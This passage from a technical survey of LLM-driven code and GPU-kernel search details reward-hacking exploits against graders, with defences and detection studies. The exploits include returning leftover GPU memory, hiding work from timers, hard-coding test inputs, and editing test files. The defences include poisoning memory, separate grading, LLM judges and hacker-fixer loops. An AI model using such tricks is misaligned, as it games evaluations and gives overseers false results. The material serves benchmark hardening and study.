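torch.allclose(result, expected)   # True if the candidate got block 1
```

1. The grader runs the reference, which writes the product into block 1 of the GPU's memory.
2. `torch.tril` copies the product into block 2 and sets everything above the diagonal to zero. Those entries are zero already, so both blocks now hold the right answer.
3. The reference finishes. PyTorch marks block 1 as free but doesn't erase it, because erasing takes time and the next user will normally overwrite it.
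4. The candidate requests a block of the same size and receives block 1.
5. The candidate returns the block without writing to it. The grader compares block 1 with block 2 and finds a match.
6. The grader times the candidate, which takes almost no time because it does no work.

If the candidate runs first, its block contains data left over from something else and the check fails, so reversing the order is a simple test for this exploit.

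A kernel can also pass the correctness check by accident. If a bug prevents it from launching, it writes nothing, and the grader reads the correct answer left over in memory. The source code may look like an honest attempt, but the search will record the broken kernel as the fastest correct one so far.

### The shortcuts and their defences

The first four rows below are the most common shortcuts the team had seen, as listed in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. The fifth has become just as important.

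| Shortcut | Main defence |
|---|---|
| A kernel does nothing and returns leftover memory | Overwrite free memory first, or keep the reference in another process |
| The program contains a kernel but never calls it | Record which kernels actually run |
| The program calls an existing library instead of a new kernel | Search the code for forbidden calls |
| The work takes place where the timer doesn't measure it | Wait for the whole GPU, and reject impossible speeds |
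| The program works only on inputs like those in the test | Vary the inputs |

The grader can overwrite, or *poison*, the memory with NaN ("not a number"), a value that fails every comparison. An output that the candidate never wrote to will then fail the check.

Running a candidate program in a separate process helps prevent gaming only if the process keeps the candidate apart from its grader. *KernelZero* (2026) runs each candidate in its own process, one at a time on each GPU, because programs that share a GPU can slow each other down or run out of memory. This protects candidates from one another, but if the reference program runs in the candidate's process, its answer may still be in memory that the candidate can read. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead keeps the timer and the accuracy test in processes that the generated kernel can't reach, so the kernel can't alter them either.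 Coding agents with access to a whole workspace need a similar separation from their grader.

Neither poisoning nor a separate process stops a candidate from storing an answer that it calculated itself. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents whose kernels did the work once and returned the stored output in later timed runs. The researchers added rules against this to each agent's prompt, but CacheCraft showed that prompt rules are weaker than enforcement in code. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes an option to change the inputs and their memory addresses between runs so that the candidate can't recognise them.

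The training environment in *Dr. Kernel* (2026) checks that a program uses its kernel by recording what runs. One model had written code that skipped its kernel depending on whether PyTorch was in training or evaluation mode. The environment now runs each program in both modes and marks it wrong if no kernel written in Triton, a GPU programming language, runs in either. A program could still pass this check by launching a trivial kernel and ignoring its output. Replacing the kernel with one that does nothing would expose this, because the program's answer would not change. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) analyses the code to see whether the program can reach the kernel, then uses GPT-5 to look for other tricks.

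Library calls produce correct output and their measured speed is real, so they are a shortcut only because the task is to write a new kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) blocked 13 shortcut submissions when each model had one attempt per task and 30 when it had five. These included programs that called the function they were supposed to replace.

### Hiding work from the timer

A program that launches a kernel doesn't wait for it to finish. The GPU puts the work in a queue, called a *stream*, and the program continues. *RealisticTritonBench* shows how a candidate can exploit this by putting the real work in a second stream and returning immediately. A timer that waits only for the default stream then measures little more than the launch. The second stream may finish before the grader checks the output, in which case the answer is correct.

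*RealisticTritonBench* avoids this by running the kernel inside a complete language model serving system and measuring how quickly the system produces text. Delayed work then either slows the system down or causes wrong output.

A calculation of the fastest possible time provides a further safeguard. A kernel can't finish before the GPU has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so

minimum time = max(operations / peak speed, bytes / memory bandwidth).

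The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be wrong, unless the kernel does less arithmetic.

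*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark, scores kernels against such limits. A kernel gets 0.5 if it matches a strong baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. The benchmark also fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache and runs submissions in isolated processes. The researchers flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own optimising agent for reward hacking.

The limit, like the filter for circle-packing scores, catches only impossible results, so a kernel that skips part of the work can still get past it with a plausible time.

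### A kernel that was 374 times as fast

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed the largest speed-up on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right output was always identical to the input, and the speed-up needed no access to the grader's memory or timer.

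GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. If so, the program returned the input unchanged, which was 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For any other size, it called a proper ReLU kernel.

Zhang and colleagues kept the size fixed and multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative numbers exposed the shortcut. Testing other sizes would not have caught it, because the program would have switched to a kernel that didn't use the shortcut.

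Checking for impossibly short runtimes would also have caught the false speedup. Reading and writing a matrix of that size moves about 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU in the study. A kernel within that limit could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

### How much of the speed-up survived

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana ran a new version of their system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 after they removed the tasks they considered compromised.

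That doesn't mean half of the original gain came from cheating, because for about 60 of the nearly 90 tasks the researchers excluded, the only listed fault was a wasteful reference. In one, the reference treats a diagonal matrix as a full one, so it spends almost all its time multiplying by zero. A kernel that skips the zeros ran 51 times as fast. It computes the right product by a sensible method, but its speed-up shows only that the reference was slow. The 2025 announcement had given a speed-up of about 57 for the same operation, so that figure may not have depended on the memory exploit at all.

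*KernelBench-Verified* also found that a slow reference inflated speed-ups more than cheating did. When Zhang and colleagues tested correctness more strictly and turned on TF32, the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. TF32 is a faster and slightly less precise way to multiply matrices, and PyTorch users can enable it with one line of code.

| Tasks (GPT-5.5) | Original test | Stricter correctness test only | TF32 only | Both |
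|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 | – | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | – | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models produced a kernel that passed the original test and failed the stricter one. Some of these failures were ordinary bugs. For example, one kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which worked for the original inputs but gave large errors when the inputs were three times as big.

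Of the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both changes, two language models agreed that six were suspicious, and a manual review confirmed four as hacks. This is under 1%, but it excludes any shortcut that only one of the two judges noticed. The models that wrote the kernels also had no feedback from the grader, whereas Lin and colleagues' figure of 14.5% comes from an agent that repeatedly improved its kernels against a score. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, but one would expect a higher rate when a search can select for shortcuts.

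### What the stricter tests still miss

Du and colleagues measured how well the tests catch faulty kernels. They started with correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and introduced 10,303 small faults, such as a missing synchronisation step or a loop that stops too early. For 7,384 of these, they found a valid input on which the faulty kernel gave a detectably wrong answer. The official test missed 16.9% of those 7,384 faults, including 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 78.6% of those that reduced numerical precision. Because the faults were planted, these figures show how much faulty code the test could let through but don't measure how often models try to exploit it.

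The official test even accepts a softmax kernel that returns only zeros. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in the list, the average share is about 0.0000025, while the test allows an error of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues reduced the allowed error to 0.001, but that is still 400 times the average share. Their rescaled inputs can't push any share above about 0.00001, so by this arithmetic the zeros would pass their test too.

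*KernelBench-Verified* detects 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the official test. Du and colleagues attribute 4.5 points to the smaller tolerance and 4.0 to the new inputs. Because the input sizes never change, *KernelBench-Verified* can't detect faults that appear only when the data doesn't divide evenly among the GPU's threads. Zhang and colleagues fixed the sizes deliberately because writing a kernel for one size is a legitimate optimisation.

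Harsher tests eventually reject correct kernels. Two correct kernels can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, and large inputs of mixed sign magnify the difference. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that tests kernels with inputs of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They did better by choosing inputs according to the faults each one exposed. Two inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, or 94.8% of faults not used to choose them, while the five official inputs caught 83.1%.

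For some tasks, no test of the output can catch a kernel that skips the computation. One task runs a convolution and later applies softmax to lists that contain a single number, so the softmax always returns 1. A kernel from Sakana's follow-up hard-codes that 1, which makes its output correct for every possible input, and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source still contains the convolution, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can drop it. Zhang and colleagues removed three similar tasks whose correct output is always zero. The Stanford team repaired many such tasks in KernelBench v0.1, but warns that new exploits appear whenever it closes old ones, and recommends reading the code of any kernel with a high score.

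### Why the model gets to write the whole routine

With a narrower interface, the engine could supply a correct kernel for each operation and let the model's policy choose only settings, such as how to divide the data among threads. The policy would never handle the output, so it could not return leftover memory or skip a step.

It would also miss the largest legitimate gains. In KernelBench's version of GELU, another simple operation, PyTorch runs seven kernels, each of which reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back. GPT-5.5 combined them into one kernel that reads each number once and writes only the final result. The combined kernel ran 8.5 times as fast, used about half the memory and passed all of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Changing the settings of the seven original kernels could not have removed the six intermediate results.

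PyTorch includes a compiler that can combine steps like these automatically. A policy could choose among the compiler's transformations, which are all meant to preserve the result, but it would be limited to those the compiler's designers had thought of. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* attributes the difficulty of writing kernels to designing the parallel computation, managing memory and adapting to specific hardware, and a fixed engine would take over these decisions.

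The way a kernel organises its steps can greatly affect its speed and memory use. FlashAttention, which people designed, reorganises the attention calculation in language models so that its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and it runs two to four times as fast as the standard method. An engine that fixed the steps of standard attention would not have allowed this change.

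## Coding agents with access to the workspace: separate grading and detection

A model that writes a GPU kernel controls what happens inside one program, but a coding agent can also open files and run commands. Suppose the designer of the delivery search tells an agent to change only the body of `next_parcel`. The agent could still read the file of test days, alter the module that computes travel times, or replace the Python installation that runs the evaluator, because the instruction doesn't limit what it can access.

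NIST, the US standards institute, warns that letting agents run code gives them many new, unintended ways to solve a task. It counts any such solution as cheating, even if the prompt didn't forbid it, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

Designers accept the risk because agents get better results. In experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, agents that could test and debug their circle packings scored 2.63599. With the same model and the same budget of 40 million tokens, OpenEvolve, where the model only sends back code, scored 2.54142 with more than three times as many programs. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent modify OR-Tools, an optimisation library of 680,000 lines, with no region marked for editing. After 50 rounds, the modified solver scored 13.2% above the original on 300 problems.

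### Vesper: a second agent inspects each program

Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, produced the circle-packing scores above ten billion. It stores every candidate as a branch of a code repository that also holds the evaluation code. In each round, an agent gets its own copy of the parent branch and may read, edit and run anything in it for up to an hour. The separate copies stop parallel agents from overwriting each other's files, but each agent can still read and edit the evaluation code in its own copy.

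Vesper relies on detection instead. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the packing problem or exploits the scoring. A flagged program can't become a parent. The second agent always ran on GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker of the two models in the study.

When the stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, wrote the programs, the second agent flagged 7.8% of them, an average of 26 out of 338 per run. (The paper's text gives 29 out of 352, perhaps from a single run.) The share rose to 16.6% when the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts. Ishibashi and colleagues don't explain this rise, and two runs per setting are too few to rely on it. The second agent flagged none of the weaker model's programs.

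Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. Two models are thin evidence for this, especially as the weaker one judged its own work and may have missed its own hacks. But the runs without detection also support the conclusion. The weaker model's highest recorded scores in those runs were 2.63598 and 2.63586, so any hack it may have found did not outscore an honest packing.

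The study gives no error rates for the judge. The scores offer some indirect evidence, since no accepted program scored above 2.63599 in any run with detection. Any hack the judge missed therefore scored no better than the best honest packings. The results don't show how many honest programs the judge rejected.

Detection didn't visibly improve the results either. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but the best valid packing scored the same with and without it. With the database switched on, the best score was lower with detection (2.63110 against 2.63599). The inspections also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

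The weaker model also scored lower with detection, for example 2.62721 against 2.63586 without it. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the resources used by the inspections, but the number of programs fell only from 110 to 101, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

### EvilGenie: three detectors compared with human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well several detectors work. Agents received 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each workspace held the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, all of which the agent could change. The researchers secretly held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

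They looked for three warning signs:

- The program passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one.
- The agent has edited or deleted the test files.
- A language model that reads the problem and the final program judges it to be a hack.

People then reviewed the flagged cases, 27 in all.

Nine problems had faulty tests, which either contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. On these, GPT-5 hard-coded answers in four cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in three and Gemini 2.5 Pro in two. On the other 145 problems, GPT-5 did so in one case, Claude Sonnet 4 in three and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, though Gemini once edited the test script.

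The held-out tests added little. On the 145 sound problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were heuristics, programs that handle many inputs without solving the general problem. Only two had hard-coded answers, and the GPT-5 judge also caught both.

The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's heuristic programs, which passed every visible and hidden test because the hidden cases were a random sample of the same set and had the same gaps. They missed at least two of Claude's three hard-coding attempts on sound problems as well. Those programs failed even the visible tests, so they never showed the pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones. This second kind of miss matters less in a program search, since a program that fails the visible tests wouldn't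 score well. Gabor and colleagues still see a use for held-out tests as a first filter that takes little effort to run, because no program with hard-coded answers passed them all on a sound problem.

Edit detection mostly caught Gemini cleaning up by deleting the test script after its program had passed. This happened five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), and the programs were correct. The one real edit to the script also accompanied a correct solution. Edit detection shows with certainty that a file has changed, but not whether the change helped the program pass.

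On sound problems, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as judges made only one error between them across 290 submissions from GPT-5 and Claude, a false alarm by GPT-5. The published rates imply that only four of those submissions were hacks, so catching every hack meant catching four. GPT-3.5 missed all four. People only spot-checked the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a hack that fooled every detector could have been counted as honest.

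With the faulty problems included, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation group, found the same miss rate and a 4.6% false-alarm rate on more complex tasks. They expect judges to struggle more with large codebases than with short contest programs.

*EvilGenie* also reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less often, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger models hack more. But the benchmark stayed the same, so the stronger models may hack on harder tasks instead.

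### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Detecting cheating doesn't fix the tests that allow it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried to repair such tests automatically. They first checked 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks by telling three frontier models to pass each task's tests without doing the work. The models couldn't see the tests, yet they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Some found answers in unprotected files, and others replaced a system tool with a fake. Because the models were told to cheat, the figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

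A language model decided which successes were hacks. People checked its verdicts on 49 tasks and found no false alarms.

The repair loop uses three agents:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without solving the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer studies a successful attempt and changes the tests to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If its solution passes the new tests, the change stays. If not, the system discards the change and sends the fixer a record of the failure.

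The loop runs for at most ten rounds. Fixers share repairs that apply to more than one task, and rounds that only import fixes from other tasks don't count toward the limit. In most rounds the hacker can read the tests, an advantage a real agent wouldn't have.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then attacked the repaired tests with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some attacks, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a hint describing a published exploit.

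| Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one matrix multiplication task, which shares its test code with the other tasks. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The reference never used PyTorch's standard function for loading a custom kernel, so the fixer got no signal when its changes blocked that function. The loop's final tests rejected every legitimate kernel as well as every attack.

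The 98% in the table comes from an extra repair after the loop ended. Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer an honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The attacks still failed after this change, so the 0% didn't come only from rejecting everything. But the loop needed a solver that writes varied solutions, which it lacked on KernelBench.

On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the share of honest solutions that passed fell by 11 points even with a model as solver. A change is kept if one honest solution passes, even if the change blocks others. In a task about debugging a regression, the fixer compared the program's calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest solutions that had sensibly changed the quantity to minimise.

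Better tests cannot fix some tasks. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Grading in a separate environment

All eight published exploits for Terminal Bench tampered with the machine that the agent and the tests shared. The most successful relied on a process that kept running after the agent had finished. It worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% afterwards. Moving the tests to another machine prevents this whole group of attacks.

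Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement in the training of Beam, a large open-weight model. On software tasks, the agent works in one environment and submits a patch, a list of changes to the source code. The system applies the patch in a second environment and runs the tests there, so any other changes the agent made in the first environment don't carry over. For some command-line tasks, Reflection AI at first let the agent and the tests share an environment, but found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and separated them.

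The patch itself still crosses over, and so does anything wrong with it.

| Shortcut | Does separate grading remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changed test files or system tools on the agent's machine | Yes | |
| A leftover process, or an answer left in shared memory | Yes | |
| A patch whose own code interferes with the tests as they run | No | Reject changes to test settings; run the candidate in its own process |
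| An answer found in the project's history or online | No | Remove later history; cut the network |
| Hard-coded answers to known tests | No | Held-out tests; a judge |
| An incomplete solution that weak tests accept | No | Better tests |

Reflection AI added defences for several of these. It removed later versions of the code from each repository. A model judge read the code of each submission that passed the tests, and a successful hack earned zero reward. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent with a catalogue of known hacks tried to cheat on each one, and the company dropped every task where the agent succeeded. The report does not give hacking rates with and without these measures, so their separate effects are unknown.

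They also did not make the finished model reliably honest. In 6 of 44 attempts in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests.

Feedback from the grader can also contain more than a score. In two of the 90 runs that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited, programs deliberately failed or raised errors so that the error messages would return the results of their own calculations. No hidden test data leaked. However, 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed where the evaluator's file was stored. No program used that information, and the researchers later restricted the feedback.

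An agent that can read the evaluator but not change it can still adapt to it. Ai and colleagues ran three agent systems on a signal-filtering task, with and without access to the evaluator's source code and its fixed test cases. Access raised the score by 0.093 on average, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signals. One system kept about half of its gain on the new signals, while the other two scored slightly worse there with access than without it. On circle packing, which has only one case to solve, access changed the score by less than 1%.

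It isn't always clear whether a system hides its evaluator. According to *CORAL*, the system's grader sits in a private folder that agents can't open, but Ai and colleagues write that CORAL directs its agents to read the evaluator's source.

A well-protected evaluator can also be wrong. *AgentDiscover* scores candidates outside the agent's sandbox, but it inherited a flawed evaluator for the same signal-filtering task. After the researchers corrected the evaluator, the system's score fell from 0.9259 to 0.7948, and its lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016.

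In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues describe a search that reached a perfect security score on 30 tasks, on which the original software had scored 46.7. When they read the code the winning version produced, they found it wasn't secure.

### A judge that can err, or a barrier with gaps

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found that each barrier stopped only the kind of attack it targeted. They scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks through two routes, changing the evaluation code and reading the test data during training. With no barriers, both routes worked in all 120 episodes per model. Scoring with a clean outside copy of the evaluator stopped all the tampering but none of the data leaks, and blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Only the two barriers together stopped both kinds of attack, and the scripts tried no others.

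Two small models working without a script changed the evaluation code in half of their episodes and never read the test data. Locking the evaluator alone would have been enough, though a designer couldn't have known that beforehand. The lock increased median running time by 25 to 31%, but in control episodes where the agent changed nothing, both barriers together added only about 2%.

A judge can recognise a hack that nobody has seen before, so it doesn't need a list of known hacks, and the agent can be left free to change anything. But it has to check hundreds of programs in a search and can misjudge any of them. If Vesper's judge had missed one hack in six, as GPT-5 did in *EvilGenie*, and all 26 programs it flagged per run were real hacks, about five more per run would have got through. A single hack with a high enough score can dominate a search. Vesper's recorded scores suggest that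 its judge missed fewer hacks than this, or that the ones it missed scored poorly. With a false-alarm rate of 1 to 5%, the judge would also have rejected between 3 and 15 legitimate programs per run.

Selection makes the judge's misses worse because it removes the programs the judge catches, and later programs can inherit the tricks it missed. If the agent also learns which programs the judge rejected, it can look for a version that passes. *Evo-Bench* lists evading its safeguard against looking up answers as a separate form of hacking.

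Several judges can reduce the errors. NIST (2025) has three models read the full record of an agent's work, averages their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and reports cases that average at least 5. This helps less if the models tend to miss the same violations. A plain check is better still for violations that code can recognise. *AlgoEvo* (2026) counts every evaluation and discards a run if the count doesn't match the number of candidates, or if a program has called the scoring function directly.

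NIST recommends both closing loopholes and reviewing transcripts, and the order affects how much work the review takes. Vesper's judge inspects each program after scoring. In Beam's training, separate grading already prevents tampering with the test machine, and the judge reads only submissions that pass the tests, so it has fewer programs to read and fewer kinds of tricks to look for.

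## What a narrow interface costs: whole algorithms, rule languages and later freezing

It is hard to measure how much a search gains when the model may write more of the program. In the weak Schur problem, for example, the solver that reached 207 instead of 195 could revise its choices, but it also had hints. Four studies from 2026 add evidence by changing either how much the model may write or when the restriction begins.

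### ATLAS: whole algorithms instead of one function

A fixed engine determines much of an algorithm before the search begins. If the engine builds delivery routes one customer at a time, the model can improve the choice of the next customer, but it can't add a later stage that swaps customers between routes. In *ATLAS*, Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model write the complete algorithm, constrained only by the format of the problem and the solution. They call this "scaffold-free", but they remove only the engine, since the evaluator and the test data stay fixed.

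They tested four problems: planning routes for vans with limited capacity, planning those routes with delivery time windows, ordering jobs that pass through a series of machines (flow shop), and assigning facilities to locations so that goods travel as little as possible.

Three earlier methods, EoH, ReEvo and MCTS-AHD, evolved a single function inside an engine that builds a solution step by step. A fourth, EoH-Full, selected parents as EoH did but let the model write whole algorithms. The table shows the percentage by which each method's average result was above that of the best human-designed solver, so lower is better.

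| Method | Model writes | Routes | Routes with time windows | Flow shop | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | One function | 21.11 | 20.71 | 3.91 | 1.52 |
| ReEvo | One function | 29.07 | 35.16 | 3.91 | 1.99 |
| MCTS-AHD | One function | 24.39 | 21.51 | 2.84 | 2.01 |
| EoH-Full | Whole algorithm | 3.82 | 4.52 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| ATLAS | Whole algorithm | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Every method used GPT-5 mini with the same settings, the same 5 to 7 million tokens per run (depending on the problem) and the same limit on running time, so the free methods didn't win by using more tokens. Each method had five runs, with 31 problem instances for training and 31 new ones for the test.

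Still, the whole gain can't be credited to the freedom to write a complete algorithm, because EoH-Full also had different prompts and a repair step for failed programs. Yazdani and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the scaffold. Programs can also use the same time limit differently. A rule that builds routes in one pass finishes once it has placed the last customer, while a complete algorithm can keep improving its routes for the full 30 seconds.

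The engine was also weak for routing. Many of the best ATLAS programs repeatedly remove part of a solution and rebuild it. An engine could do this too and let the model write only the rule for what to remove, but none of the three narrow methods had such an engine. On the flow shop problem, a hand-written method called NEH, which also constructs a schedule without improving it afterwards, was 2.81% above the best solver, compared with 2.84% for the best evolved function. So some of the loss probably comes from stopping after one construction, whether a person or a model writes the rule.

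The benefit of giving the model more freedom varied widely between problems. On routes, moving from EoH to EoH-Full cut the gap by 17.3 percentage points, and moving from EoH-Full to ATLAS cut it by another 3.7. On facilities, the same two steps cut it by 0.2 and 0.9 points. EoH-Full and ATLAS give the model the same freedom, so the second gain comes from ATLAS's search method, which keeps a varied archive of programs, sorted by the similarity of their code and descriptions, and works on several kinds of algorithm at once.

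On a small flow shop problem with 25 jobs and 5 machines, EoH, which uses the narrow interface, came within 0.31% of the best solver, compared with 0.52% for EoH-Full. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, EoH-Full did better, at 2.53% above the best solver compared with 6.81% for EoH.

### Checking an algorithm that has no engine

Without an engine, nothing prevents an illegal move while the program runs, so the evaluator checks everything at the end. The program returns only a solution, such as a list of routes. The evaluator tests the format and every constraint, then computes the cost itself. A program that fails on any of the 31 training instances gets no score. The model has one chance to repair it and is given the type of failure and the error messages, but not the instance that caused the failure. The repaired program must then pass on all 31.

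This prevents the lost-parcel shortcut as reliably as an engine would, because a route list that omits a customer is invalid. It offers less protection against candidates using forbidden information. Candidates run in separate processes with time and memory limits, but they can open files and use the network. Yazdani and colleagues state that this is "not a security sandbox" and advise running the code in a disposable virtual machine.

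A program that imported an existing routing library, for example, would return valid routes and pass every check, like the borrowed SAT solvers that Green and colleagues found. Yazdani and colleagues report no such case. They inspected the code of the algorithms they present, and they describe multi-stage heuristics.

### ReForge: the same policy in three forms

ATLAS compares two extremes. He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, compared smaller steps, on a task where the policy's output is always the same.

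A video player downloads a film in four-second chunks and chooses a quality for each one. If the quality is too high for the network, playback stalls. The score for a chunk is

bitrate − 4.3 × seconds stalled − change in bitrate,

with bitrates in megabits per second (Mbps). He and Liu kept five existing controllers fixed and called them experts. Before each chunk, the policy names one expert, and that expert chooses the quality. The language model wrote this policy in three forms.

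**Form I** is a list of at most 24 if-then rules. The model builds the quantities in the rules, such as the average download speed over the last five chunks, from a fixed set of operators. It also defines ranges such as "high", which can overlap. In the rules written by Claude Opus 4.7, a speed of 6 Mbps counts as 25% "very high" and 75% "not very high". The rules match the first label to an expert called Merina and the second to one called Pensieve, so the engine picks Pensieve.

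**Form II** uses the same rules but can also refer to the quality that each expert proposes and to the policy's own recent switches.

**Form III** has the same information as Form II, but the model writes two Python functions. The functions may not import anything, define classes or use names that begin with an underscore.

A program checks each answer before use. For the first two forms, it confirms that the rules refer only to operators, ranges and experts that exist, and that no two rules have the same conditions. For Form III, it searches the code for forbidden constructs and then runs it on 20 invented viewing sessions. It rejects the code if a call crashes or returns anything other than an expert's name. When it rejects an answer, the program returns it to the model with the reason, such as a rule that uses an undefined range. The model gets three attempts in total.

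This check is the only feedback at this stage. The model receives each expert's score when run alone, but never its own policy's score. The procedure also keeps the first answer that passes rather than selecting by the policy's score, so there is no score to game.

| | Form I | Form II | Form III |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers rejected | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Score, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.6280 | 1.6280 | 1.6279 |
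| Score, gpt-oss-120b | 1.6135 | 1.6281 | 1.6254 |
| Score, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.5337 | 1.5337 | 1.6275 |

The scores are averages over the five sets of network recordings that the model's measurements came from. All three rejected answers had formatting faults, such as a function name with a leading underscore, and each model fixed its fault on the second attempt. Each form had only three answers, so the equal rejection rates mean little.

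Form III has the highest average, but only because Qwen's rules in the other forms sent unstable connections to an expert that the measurements showed was weak on them. The test also had almost no room for improvement, since Pensieve alone scores 1.6280 and choosing the best expert for each set of recordings would score 1.6305. As with Qian's options, the possible gain is too small to show whether freedom helps.

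A wider interface is of little use if the model has no evidence for how to use it. The models hardly used the freedom they had. None of the Form II rules used the additional information, and none of the Python programs read the experts' proposals. Opus's stated reason was that no measurement linked this information to which expert was best.

The freedom in Form III allowed a new type of mistake, confusing units of speed. gpt-oss-120b calculated download speed in bits per second but compared it with 3,000, a threshold that makes sense in kilobits. Nearly every connection exceeds 3,000 bits per second, so the program chose Merina for about half of all chunks. Qwen made the opposite error, calculating in megabits and requiring at least 2,500. No connection reached that speed, so its program never chose Merina. Both programs passed the check because they always returned a valid name. In the first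 two forms, the engine calculates the speed, always in kilobits per second.

### When ReForge shows the model its score

The policies from this first stage did badly on 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi recordings, which the measurements hadn't covered. He and Liu then let Opus revise its Form I rules as each new network arrived, this time showing it how the current rules scored. This reintroduces selection on a score, so each revision must pass a fixed test to be accepted. The average score over all networks must rise by at least 0.01, and no network's score may fall more than 0.01 below its best so far. The test runs the old and new rules on identical sessions, with different random noise from the sessions shown to the model.

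The test accepted 12 of 40 revisions over three repetitions. The average score on separate test recordings rose from 1.427 to 1.794, an increase far larger than any difference between the forms. New measurements and feedback mattered more here than a more expressive language.

The restriction to five experts also limits performance, but it is unclear by how much. Choosing the best expert for each set of recordings would score 1.861. The best possible sequence of qualities would score 2.123, but finding it requires knowing the future network speed, which no real policy does. He and Liu also point to a simple controller outside the pool that beat ReForge on one 5G dataset, 3.905 to 3.829. But an expert inside the pool scored 4.026 there, so better rules could have closed that gap without a wider interface.

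A narrow interface also leaves a language model less to contribute. When He and Liu replaced the model with random changes to the same rules, under the same acceptance test, the score still reached 1.771. Each round took 83 minutes instead of 2.6, because the random search had to simulate about 63 sets of rules for each one it submitted.

### MemEvo: a language that the model can extend

A rule language can only express what its designer thought of. In CacheCraft, the researchers redesigned the interface themselves after the search stalled. *MemEvo* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) let the model add to the language during the search.

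Their programs manage memory for a system that watches a video stream and answers questions about it. The program must choose what to keep before the question arrives. The memory has three parts: the last four frames, a selection of earlier frames, and condensed summaries of longer stretches. This structure is fixed, with slots for choices such as when to save a frame, what to discard when the memory is full, and how to summarise.

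The model can fill a slot with an existing operator or write the code for a new one. A new operator must follow rules on its input and output types, what it may access and how much memory it may use. After a preliminary check, it joins the library, where later programs can use it. The evaluator and the models that summarise the video and answer the questions stay fixed.

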